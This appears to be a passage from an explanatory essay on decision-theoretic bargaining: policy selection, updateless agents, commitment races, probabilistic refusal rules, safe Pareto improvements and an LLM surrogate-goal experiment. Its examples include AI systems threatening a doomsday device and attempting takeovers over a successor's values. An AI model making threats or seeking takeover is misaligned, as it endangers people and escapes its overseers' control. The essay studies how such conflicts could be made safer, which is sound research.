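In the version where it fails, the predictor has the stronger axioms. The agent has enough time to establish what the predictor will do, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. If the closed box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this in advance, so the box is empty. A commenter observed that the agent's choice is defensible, since it has no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. But a more trusting agent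 would get $999,000 more.

The 10-dollar game has the same structure, and Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats it as related to this puzzle. R takes the role of the predictor, and S takes the role of the agent. The main difference is that R gains 4 units from S's mistake, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from the agent's mistake.

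### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

In both games, the agent would do better to decide how it will act before it works out what the other side has done, but it would also like to use some of what it learns later. Demski combined early decision with later learning in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His construction uses a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and refines them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether claims are true. Early on, it might give a 50% probability to the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is even, but after enough computing the probability will be close to 0 or 100%.

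Let *n* be the time at which the agent has to act, and let *f*(*n*) be a much earlier time. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the logical inductor until time *f*(*n*).
2. It considers a range of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and produces an action as output.
3. It uses the inductor's early beliefs to estimate how well each policy would do, and chooses the best.
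4. It goes on running the inductor until time *n*.
5. It feeds these later beliefs into the policy it chose, and takes the action that comes out.

The agent also sometimes tries other policies, in a way the early inductor can't predict, so that its estimates come from experience of their results.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the inductor can't yet calculate the contents of the closed box at time *f*(*n*), but it may have learned that the predictor is usually right. If it estimates that the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000, because the closed box will then be full just 1% of the time. So the agent chooses to take only the closed box. By time *n*, it has worked out that the box is full, but its policy is still to leave the $1,000 behind.

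The short first stage also makes the agent easy to predict. The predictor doesn't have enough computing power to follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can follow the part that selects the policy, which is the only part it needs to follow.

The agent can do slightly better by randomizing. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box. The agent can then take only that box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes otherwise, which averages almost $1,000,050.

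The construction can also protect S in the demand game. At time *f*(*n*), S does not know what R will demand, but it can compare policies. If R foresees S's policy, S earns 1 by adjusting its demand to fit R's and 5 by always demanding 5. S therefore chooses to demand 5, and it still does so after learning R's demand.

As in the earlier calculations, fitting in is the better of these two policies if more than 80% of rivals are stubborn. To choose between them, S has to estimate that share at time *f*(*n*), when it still knows very little.

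### No rule for how early

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", because it works only if someone chooses *f*(*n*) well. The inductor has to run long enough to form sensible beliefs, but not so long that it learns the facts the agent needs to ignore.

If S chooses its policy too early, its beliefs may be close to nonsense. It might think that nearly all rivals give way to a demand for 9, and commit to making it. If S chooses too late, it already knows that R will demand 9, and the best policy it can find is to accept 1. Suppose S's beliefs become sensible after 200 steps and it learns R's demand after 600. It should then choose somewhere in between. But S doesn't know those numbers in advance, and R can lower the second by making its demand easier to work out. If R's demand is obvious after 100 steps, S learns it before its beliefs are sensible, so there is no good time to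 choose.

In *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post with a rougher version of the idea, Demski wrote that agents should make decisions as early as they sensibly can, though he said it was not clear what "sensible" should mean. A commenter on that post gave a reason to lean towards deciding early: the agent can still choose to postpone the matter, but once it has waited, it can't go back and decide sooner.

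One suggested refinement is to add more stages. The agent would choose how to choose a policy at a very early time, choose the policy a little later, and act later still. According to a reply under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, this can help in particular cases but leaves the main problem in place. Each extra stage gives more protection against harmful knowledge, but it also gives more power to an earlier and more ignorant version of the agent. The reply argued that no general solution is possible. To choose the right moment, an agent would need to know which facts to ignore, and it could know this only by having already thought about them or by luck.

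Rivals make the choice harder, because they can try to influence which policy the agent learns to prefer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent might do well by cooperating slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. Demski noted that a shrewd opponent could refuse to cooperate with such an agent and cooperate only with a much more generous one. An agent that learned from the results might then become that generous.

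The rivals may also choose policies the same way. Demski expected that the outcome could change dramatically if two agents used different versions of *f*(*n*), but he did not know what would happen. If one agent chooses at step 100 and its rival chooses at step 200, the first may be able to count on the second to take its policy into account. Both then have a reason to choose earlier, which turns the choice of *f*(*n*) into a race.

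### Updateless agents and their starting beliefs

Demski described his agent as "mostly updateless". A fully updateless agent chooses its policy from its prior, the beliefs it started with, and follows that policy whatever it learns later. Soares and Fallenstein defend this approach by arguing that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that acts on its observations, but the reverse isn't true. So choosing a policy is never worse, judged from the prior, and is sometimes better.

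A standard example is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1,000, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because paying was part of the policy that was best before the toss.

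Martín Soto explains in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, could replace the coin. An agent that expects to play this game has a reason not to let its behaviour depend on that digit, though it may also have good reasons to use the digit for other purposes. Soto argues that every piece of information involves the same trade-off. Using it helps an agent respond to its situation, but ignoring it can prevent others from exploiting that response.

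R's demand is also a fact that S can work out, so an updateless S has to decide from its prior whether to let its own demand depend on R's. Like the blindfolded agent, it will demand 9 if its prior gives a probability above 5/9 that its rival will foresee its demand and adapt. Two updateless agents with priors like that will clash, because neither will change its demand even if it learns that the other is going to demand 9. Soto concludes that updatelessness doesn't end commitment races, because the agents' priors now determine whether they clash.

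Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, a rival can influence it by choosing what the agent will find. If it doesn't, the agent has still made the decision in ignorance.

A commenter proposed a compromise in which agents would ignore what they observe but use whatever they calculate, so they would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that such an agent would sometimes lose out. It would do so in the demand game, where S learns of R's demand by calculation and would give way to it. Soto doubted that all capable agents would refrain from exploiting this weakness. He also thought philosophers had shown that the line between observing and calculating is less sharp than it looks.

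### Should updateless agents race at all?

Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. In his view, learning something can harm only an agent that changes its plans as a result. An updateless agent responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant.

Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as scared to learn was partly a caricature. An updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but it has to decide beforehand whether its actions should depend on what it learns, and no rule for deciding this works for every prior. Agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies, just as agents with different ideas of fairness may.

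Another commenter took the same point further. Agents race to commit because learning about each other's commitments would harm them, so an updateless agent has no reason to race if learning can't harm it. If it found that its opponent in Chicken had committed to going straight, it might go straight often enough itself to make the opponent regret the commitment. Someone else argued that two updateless agents can't race because neither really decides first. However long each agent takes, it is only working out what its decision was always going to be.

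Soto answered that the agents don't know the result while they are working it out. An agent has no reason to race if it believes that its rival's choice is unrelated to its own. But if it believes that the rival is simulating it, even roughly, and will give way to an aggressive choice, it could choose aggression before it has thought through the alternatives.

The commenters are right that an already updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. But an agent must first become updateless, and when it does, it fixes the beliefs it will use to choose its policy. If it waits, it will have better beliefs, but it may also have learned of commitments it would rather have ignored. Choosing when to become updateless is the same problem as choosing *f*(*n*).

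Soto was also not convinced that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a system becomes more capable, beating a human at the board game Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thought that reaching an agreement without waste might be more like playing against a copy. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

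### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. In the demand game, S may never have considered that a rival could be stubborn, which is different from knowing that some rivals are stubborn but being unsure how many. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers such a gap. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy, while an open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

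Their example is a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it has gone straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and does whatever is best for itself, so it swerves if her policy is always to go straight. She therefore adopts that policy and expects to get 0.

Then the predictor goes straight. Alice realises for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning they go straight whatever her policy is. If she is closed-minded, she goes straight too, and crashes. If she is open-minded, she considers what probability *p* she should have given to crazy predictors. A policy of always going straight would have been worth −10*p* on average, and swerving when the predictor goes straight would have been worth −1. She should therefore swerve if *p* is above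 1/10. If she thinks *p* should have been 1/2, for example, swerving is worth −1 and going straight is worth −5.

A normal predictor can exploit this by foreseeing that going straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it goes straight, and she gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the policy that would have been best under its revised prior and make sure that nobody gains by drawing its attention to new possibilities. They define a version of open-mindedness for each aim and prefer the one that follows the best policy. Under the other version, Alice would go straight even if half of all predictors were crazy, which they think puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

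Their approach would help with some of hasty agents' mistakes. An agent might commit to one idea of fairness without realising that reasonable agents could hold another. If it were open-minded, it could reconsider when it encountered the other idea. But Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior, and they don't deal in detail with facts that it learns by calculation. Kokotajlo has raised the same concern about reconstructed priors. He thinks they may solve the problem for evidence from observing the world but not for evidence from reasoning.

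Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) also supports open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT). He begins with a counterfactual mugging that is repeated, with every round depending on the same coin toss. An agent that never revises its prior could keep paying long after learning how the coin landed.

Macé and colleagues suggest three reasons why an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take more computing power, or the agent may fear that it will come to hold beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. Other agents may also treat a closed-minded agent differently, because they may find a fixed policy easier to simulate than one that could still change, which would make the fixed policy a more effective commitment. In that case, an agent would gain by closing its mind before its rivals had settled their own policies, and it would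 again be under pressure to commit before it had finished learning.

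## Would it be enough to refuse unfair demands?

An agent that doesn't give in to unfair demands doesn't need to avoid learning about them. Parfit examined the case for becoming such an agent, and in 1984 he distinguished threats from warnings. "I will do X unless you do Y" is a warning if doing X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if it would be worse for the speaker too. A rival that demands 9 units and will otherwise let both sides get nothing is making a threat, because getting nothing is also worse for the rival than accepting less.

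Parfit then imagined best-responding agents that can read each other. They never knowingly do what is worse for themselves, and they are "transparent", so nobody can deceive anyone about their character. In such a world, it pays to become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats. Everyone believes a threat-fulfiller and gives way, so the threat-fulfiller can take most of the gains from any joint project or even enslave the others. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when this makes things worse. Threat-fulfillers still avoid threats they expect to lose by, so they leave a known threat-ignorer alone.

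Parfit assumed that people could make this change only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. Self-interest gives them a good reason to acquire the belief, but he denied that this makes the belief true. A false theory could require people to make themselves believe that the Earth is flat, but that would not make it flat. So the islander, whom Parfit called "rationally irrational", does something disastrous for himself and better for nobody when he keeps the coconut knowing that the bomb will go off.

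The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act can be rational because the agent benefited from intending it beforehand, even if the agent does not benefit from carrying it out. In 1984 he applied this to threats of retaliation as well as to promises to cooperate, but by 1994 he applied it only to promises. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) used the island again to argue that acting on a disposition is not necessarily rational just because the disposition is useful to have.

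A rival cares more about whether an agent will refuse than about whether refusing is rational. But the agent's view of what is rational can affect what it does. An agent that agrees with Parfit may reconsider when a threat arrives, and a rival that simulates it will foresee this. An agent that agrees with Gauthier's earlier view will hold firm, and will lose everything whenever a threatener makes a mistake.

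### Refusing some of the time

A softer policy is to refuse just often enough that R gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. Yudkowsky proposed this informally and set it out in a 2016 entry on the ultimatum game for Arbital, a reference site, with an example in which two sides split 10 units. Suppose S thinks that 5 each is fair. It accepts any demand up to 5. It accepts a higher demand *d* with a probability slightly below 5/*d*, and otherwise holds out for its own 5, so both sides get nothing. Any demand above 5 therefore gets R slightly less than 5 on average.

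The figures below leave out the small margin that makes each greedy demand slightly worse for R than asking for 5.

| R's demand | Chance that S accepts | R's average payoff | S's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The 56% for a demand of 9 is the same 5/9 threshold as in the simulation example, above which R switched to a greedy demand. In both cases, R compares a certain 5 with 9 multiplied by the chance that S gives way. Previously, S had to keep that chance down by not looking. Under this rule, S can look every time, because it decides at random instead of choosing whatever would then get it the most.

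In Yudkowsky's later online novel *planecrash*, children learn the rule by dividing sweets. Their teachers insist that a refusal is not a punishment, since someone who asks for too much may have made an honest mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post, restates the rule for a split of 10 units. S should accept a demand for 6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for 7 with a probability a little further below 5/7. R then does slightly worse on average the more it asks for.

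Many lower acceptance rates, but no higher ones, would also remove the reward for greed. One reader proposed accepting an offer of 4 units 40% of the time, an offer of 5 half the time, and so on. R would still do best by offering 5, but S would reject even that equal split half the time, so each side would average 2.5 units.

People reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes. In results his entry reports, responders accepted 79% of offers of 4, 45% of offers of 3, 27% of offers of 2 and 20% of offers of 1. Proposers therefore averaged 4.74 when they kept 6 and 1.80 when they kept 9.

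### When a clash costs more than the deal

*How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) extends the rule to games in general. An agent works out the fair payoffs and tries to coordinate on them. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in only some of the time, so that the other side gets slightly less on average than its fair payoff.

In Samin's game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they crash, each loses 100, and if both swerve, neither gains anything. The fair payoff is 2 each, which they can get on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97% of the time, so the committed driver averages 1.85, less than the fair 2. The other driver averages about −4, far better than the −100 from crashing every time.

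The same idea changes the earlier comparison between deterring some rivals and surviving others. Suppose again that each side loses *L* units it already had if they clash. R has more to lose from a clash, so S can deter it with fewer refusals. S can accept a demand for 9 with a probability just under (5 + *L*)/(9 + *L*), which is 96% when *L* is 95. The table shows how common ignorant rivals can be before S does better by conceding to everyone, if all the other rivals know S's policy and respond to it.

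| Loss to each side from a clash | Always refusing beats conceding if ignorant rivals make up less than | Yudkowsky's rule beats conceding if they make up less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 20% | 60% |
| 95 | 4% | 52% |
| 395 | 1% | 50.5% |

The strongest argument for the rule is that it limits S's losses. Always refusing becomes reckless as clashes get more destructive, but against an ignorant rival that demands 9, following the rule leaves S at most 4 units worse off on average than conceding would.

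That limit depends on R having as much to lose as S. If S loses 95 units in a clash and R loses only its share, S must still refuse a demand for 9 about 44% of the time to deter it, and S averages about −42 against a rival that has already committed. Refusing at that rate would then beat conceding only if fewer than about 9% of rivals were ignorant. S also has to know what R stands to lose. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright, which brings back the losses from always refusing.

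### When both sides are sincere

Suppose R believes it deserves 6 units and S believes 5 each is fair. If R holds to its claim, S refuses about one time in six. R then averages 5 units and S averages 3.33, so together they lose an average of 1.67 units, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

Agents A and B, who follow different bargaining solutions, disagree by more about what is fair. A claims 6.67 and B thinks A should get 5, so B accepts A's claim 75% of the time. A averages 5 and B averages 2.5. They waste a quarter of the total, whereas two agents that always refused demands they considered unfair would waste all of it.

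R can follow the rule too, instead of always holding to its claim. It thinks S deserves 4, so it gives way to S's claim of 5 just under four times in five. Suppose both sides choose at once and randomize independently. S then averages about 4 whether it asks for 5 or 4, and R averages about 5 whether it asks for 6 or 5. Each side ends up with about what the other thinks it deserves, and together they lose about 1 unit instead of 1.67.

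They could reach that result without dice. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. Each agent could prepare a series of concessions that made both sides worse off, and the two would usually meet somewhere in the middle. In the discussion, Stuart Armstrong proposed going directly to the outcome in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share, which here is 5 for R and 4 for S.

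One reader pointed out a weakness in Armstrong's version. R gets 5 whether it claims to deserve 6 or 9, so it loses nothing by exaggerating, and a slightly spiteful R would claim 9 and leave S with 1. A small penalty for each extra unit claimed would discourage exaggeration, which is why Yudkowsky's series makes the other side worse off at every step.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a theorem. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. If these sets satisfy a continuity condition, at least one outcome belongs to all of them. In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would get 1 each if both always cooperated. However, each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each also insists that, whenever it gets less than it thinks fair, the other player must lose a little. The best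 outcome that both accept is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time, which gives them 0.77 each.

These methods work only if both sides agree to use them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes an AI system called Clippy that declines. Clippy expects its rival, Friendly, to back down without a fight. If Clippy agreed to a procedure that rules out the worst conflicts, Friendly would have less to fear and might demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

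### Rivals that expected something else

Yudkowsky's rule deters a rival that knows about it and adjusts to it. DiGiovanni argues that an agent that follows the rule can't be confident of meeting such a rival. The agent doesn't adjust its own policy to the rival's, because the rival could exploit it if it did, and the rival may reason the same way. He concludes that the rule solves the whole problem only if virtually all capable agents adopt it or respond to it as intended.

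A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a case in which S announces its acceptance rates, but R replies that it locked in an offer of 2 units before learning whom it would play. R can only hope that S's dice roll leads it to accept. S can still roll, but the result can no longer change R's demand.

R's commitment may have been sensible when R made it. If R expected 70% of agents to concede and the rest to follow the rule, a demand for 9 was worth 7.8 on average. When Samin's argument came up in the discussion of DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni replied that threatening S may be a mistake *ex post*, once R knows S's policy, but R may have expected a different policy *ex ante*.

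R may also know that agents like S exist without knowing whether it is about to meet one. In an example from Yudkowsky's entry, an agent has a 70% chance of accepting a demand for 7, so the demand earns 4.90 on average. "Doves" accept the same demand 90% of the time, so it earns 6.30 from them. If more than one agent in 14 is a dove, demanding 7 earns more on average than a fair demand would. The firmer agents could compensate by refusing more often, and the entry suggests that this is one reason people are harsh.

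The same calculation is less encouraging for a demand of 9. If a quarter of agents always concede, the others have to cut their acceptance rate from 56% to 41% to keep the demand unprofitable. If more than 5/9 always concede, the demand is profitable even if everyone else always refuses. How well the rule protects S therefore depends partly on agents that S doesn't control.

S would be safer if capable agents tended to arrive at the same rule. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will. AI systems may face important negotiations before they are especially good at bargaining. Two systems might accept the same decision theory and still model a negotiation differently. And no way of bargaining is best against every opponent, so systems that learned from different opponents may have learned to bargain differently.

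Today's language models differ in how they play the ultimatum game. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found profit-maximising choices, human-like choices and unusually generous offers, depending on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a person or an AI system. This is weak evidence about more capable systems, which might all arrive at the same answer through reasoning.

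DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy commitments to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept an even split than a lopsided one. He argues that this isn't guaranteed, since some systems might have unusual values and little to lose from a conflict.

### Which side teaches the other?

Soto raised a related objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky under Kokotajlo's post. S's rule gives R a reason to adopt S's idea of fairness, but R can do the same to S. If R thinks 6 and 4 is fair, it could punish S more the further S's idea of fairness is from its own. If S then did whatever gave it the best outcome, it would adopt R's idea. The argument for each side's rule assumes that the other side will adjust, and Soto saw no neutral way to choose between those assumptions.

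Yudkowsky expected highly capable agents to choose policies that give an opponent no reward for being more sophisticated. He denied that they would play as if the prize went to whoever reasoned one level further. Against an opponent that did play that way, they would refuse every offer below 9, however sophisticated that opponent was.

Soto agreed that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but asked why most superintelligences would. The principle that nobody should gain by being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, which an agent might not share. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto added that he had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

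Yudkowsky's reply also doesn't rule out a clash. He writes in his entry that a best-responding proposer who can simulate an updateless responder will find that the responder rejects anything below 9, and will offer 9. So the same reasoning that protects an agent from bullies also leads it to take nearly everything from an opponent that always gives way. Two agents that each mistake the other for such an opponent will both hold out for 9 and get nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the entry that nobody had derived a formal solution for two updateless agents, and a reader of Samin's post recalled him saying around 2023 that the problem was still open.

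### Building in a test for exploitation

Kokotajlo proposed an agent that checks whether each option would let it be exploited, instead of fixing a particular acceptance rate. In one version, the agent uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to rule out any action that counts as letting itself be exploited. In the other, it treats being exploited as an enormous loss and then maximises its expected payoff as usual.

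The two designs can lead to different choices when the stakes are high, although Kokotajlo suspected they might be equivalent. If an agent counts being exploited as a loss of 50 units, giving in to a demand for 9 is worth −49, so it refuses when a clash would mean losing 20 units and gives in when a clash would mean losing 95. An agent with an absolute ban would refuse in both cases. A rival could therefore get its way with the first agent by making a larger threat, while the ban could lead the second into a war.

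He also thought the agent could revise its test as it learned more about ethics and bargaining, as long as it applied the current test to its own reasoning while doing so. Otherwise a rival might lead it step by step to redefine exploitation until a demand for 9 no longer counted.

DiGiovanni doubted that such a test could protect an agent robustly. He called it "kind of trivially true" that nobody can exploit an agent that never concedes to bullies. But if a rival has committed to a demand because it expected others to give in, it can still do great harm when the agent refuses.

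Kokotajlo also argued that resisting bullies becomes easier as more agents do it. A bully that expects most others to resist will expect to waste resources and get into many fights, and perhaps to face its victims joining forces. But if most agents give in, bullies have more reason to make demands, so it matters which kind of agent becomes common first.

### How the rule meets the six requirements

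Yudkowsky's rule works best when agents disagree about what is fair. They can still reach a deal most of the time if their ideas of fairness are reasonably close, and neither gains by exaggerating. The rule also removes the reward for early commitment, provided that rivals know about the rule and few other agents are doves. Against rivals that committed without knowing about it, the rule avoids the worst losses of always refusing, as long as those rivals also have a lot to lose.

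The rule lets S learn anything about R, including R's demand, but makes it harder for S to change its mind about fairness. A commenter on Samin's post asked whether an agent should reconsider its idea of fairness if others keep rejecting it. If it did, rivals could reject its claims to bring them down. Samin answered that children learning to share can adjust to each other, but an agent dealing with aliens probably should not, and certainly not towards an unequal split. If S is honestly mistaken about what it deserves, it may therefore keep losing deals.

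S can adopt the rule without anyone's consent, which is an advantage over schemes that need both sides to take part, but it still has to make the rule credible. Once R has fixed its demand at 9, S always gets more by accepting than by rolling dice, so R needs a reason to believe that S will roll them and obey the result. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its writer's attempt to use such a rule at work. The writer told an employer that the chance of staying would be 100% after the top performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one and 50% after the worst. The rating was average, and a ten-sided die came up 6, so the writer stayed. The employer never saw the roll and turned down an offer to make it verifiable. A rival with more at stake would probably want proof, and would need it before making its own commitment.

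The rule has loopholes if R can make more than one offer. Suppose R demands 9, S accepts half the time, and R offers an even split whenever S refuses. R then averages 7 and S averages 3. S could prevent this by refusing to consider a second offer, but R might have a good reason to make one, such as learning that the goods are worth more than it thought. Samin suggests rejecting early offers, explaining the policy, and rolling dice only for R's final offer. A commenter replied that S often can't tell whether a better offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

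R could also disguise how much it stands to gain. S has to count everything R gets from the deal, including hidden fees, and compare it with what R could get elsewhere. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2013 post, S considers a buyer's price unfairly low and tries to penalise the buyer by selling it only half as many paperclips. The penalty fails if the buyer can get the rest elsewhere on the same terms.

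R might even pass off its demand as a fact of nature, which would get it the concession without the risk of refusal. If a boulder rolls towards S's car, S should swerve, because refusing to swerve won't make future boulders less likely. Samin agrees, but says that S should not give way to a boulder that somebody sent to make it swerve. People seem to draw a similar distinction, since they accept an offer of 2 units much more readily when they know that the proposer was not allowed to offer more.

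DiGiovanni would mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems. He thinks it is more urgent to make sure they have a safe fallback for when their demands conflict.

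## Can agents make a clash cheaper without agreeing on what is fair?

Two countries that both claim a territory may never agree on who should have it, but both would rather settle the matter without a war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes one way to do so. Each country tells its negotiator to bargain exactly as before. If the talks fail, the countries hold a lottery instead of fighting, and each side's chance of winning the territory equals its chance of winning the war. A country that would have won the war 70% of the time still has a 70% chance of getting the territory. The countries have to agree on these odds, but they don't have to agree on who should have the territory.

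The lottery is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda mentions two historical precedents, single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

### Bargaining as if a clash were still terrible

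Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the formal idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. In their model, each player hands a game over to a representative. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't predict how the game will go. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can agree on new instructions that are sure to leave everyone at least as well off. The instructions can forbid some moves and can tell the representatives to value outcomes differently than the players do.

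In their Demand Game, two sides with competing claims can press them with more or less dangerous forces. A simplified version uses the earlier race, in which each side demands 6 of 10 units or waits. Suppose both representatives come armed, and each side loses 20 units it already had in an armed clash. Neither side will disarm alone, because an unarmed representative would be defenseless against an armed one. But the players can agree to send both representatives unarmed and have them bargain as if each side would still lose 20 units in a clash.

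| | Real loss from a clash | Chance that each side demands 6 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both armed | 20 | 4% | 4.96 |
| Both unarmed, and bargaining accordingly | 0 | 20% | 4.80 |
| Both unarmed, but bargaining as if armed | 0 | 4% | 4.99 |

These figures assume that the representatives reach the symmetric equilibrium. Disarming alone leaves both sides slightly worse off, because milder clashes are again more frequent. Instructing the representatives to bargain as if armed prevents this.

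The agreement helps even if the players get those percentages wrong. If the representatives misjudge each other and clash 30% of the time, it saves each side 6 units on average. But the benefit depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They must never choose a move when another would be better no matter what the opponent does, and they must play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who chooses which game other agents will play.

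### Surrogate goals

A single agent can get some of the same protection by adopting a surrogate goal, meaning it comes to care about something harmless so that threats will target that instead. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

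In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 just as much as her spending it on the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

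Suppose Bob's departure from the market is worth $500 to Alice, and his agent gives in to either threat 40% of the time. Carrying out either threat costs Alice $100, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales. Either threat is then worth an average of $140 to Alice (0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 100). Bob loses an average of $600 in sales if she threatens to advertise and none if she threatens to burn money. He leaves the market equally often in both cases.

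If the two threats are worth the same to Alice, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, burning money. Bob's agent can give her a reason by treating $99 burned like $100 of advertisements, which makes the harmless threat worth 60 cents more to her. DiGiovanni's agenda calls such a policy "concession-equivalent" because the agent concedes to the harmless threat as often as it would to a slightly more expensive harmful one.

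Too large a discount would be a mistake. If burning $50 worked as well as buying $100 of advertisements, Alice would gain $10 on average from threatening to burn money even when Bob's departure was worth only $100 to her, whereas threatening to advertise would have lost her $20. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) notes that making a surrogate goal cheaper to threaten has this drawback of weakening the target's bargaining position. Bob also has to guess how much each threat would cost Alice. If she can buy advertisements for less than he thinks, she will keep threatening to advertise. Baumann lists such private information as one of two main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

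A surrogate goal must also be credible, and it must not distort the agent's other behaviour. An agent that went around stopping strangers from burning money would be wasting Bob's resources. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could meet these demands, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared four methods:

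- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in which the model answers the harmless threat as it would have answered the ordinary one;
- a three-step procedure that detects a threat to burn money, translates it into an ordinary threat, and has the model answer the translation without seeing the original;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

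Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure worked about equally well, and much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because it leaves the model's answer unchanged unless it detects a threat to burn money. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model. They also tested only how the target responds, so they don't show whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to switch threats.

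### A renegotiation program, step by step

Agents that can read each other's code can build an SPI into their programs. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One, here called Fair, is inclined to demand 50% of the influence over those values whatever happens. The other, Hawk, is inclined to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if Fair refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so Fair would refuse and Hawk would trigger the device.

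A renegotiation program keeps the original program as its default and adds a check for this kind of disaster. Hawk's version works as follows:

1. It reads Fair's program to see whether that is also a renegotiation program. If not, Hawk runs its default, with the device.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both ran their defaults. Here, the device would go off.
3. It compares what the two programs propose to do instead. In this case, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without using any doomsday device.
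4. If the proposals match, Hawk plays its part in the proposed outcome.
5. If they don't match, Hawk goes ahead with its default, and the device goes off.

Fair's program has the same structure. Fair still demands 50% and Hawk still demands 80%, and they still struggle for control. But the struggle no longer involves a doomsday device, which is better for both.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents can build any Pareto improvement into programs of this kind. They also prove that any player who is sure that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate will be at least as happy with some renegotiation program as with a program that never renegotiates.

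### Which improvement should they choose?

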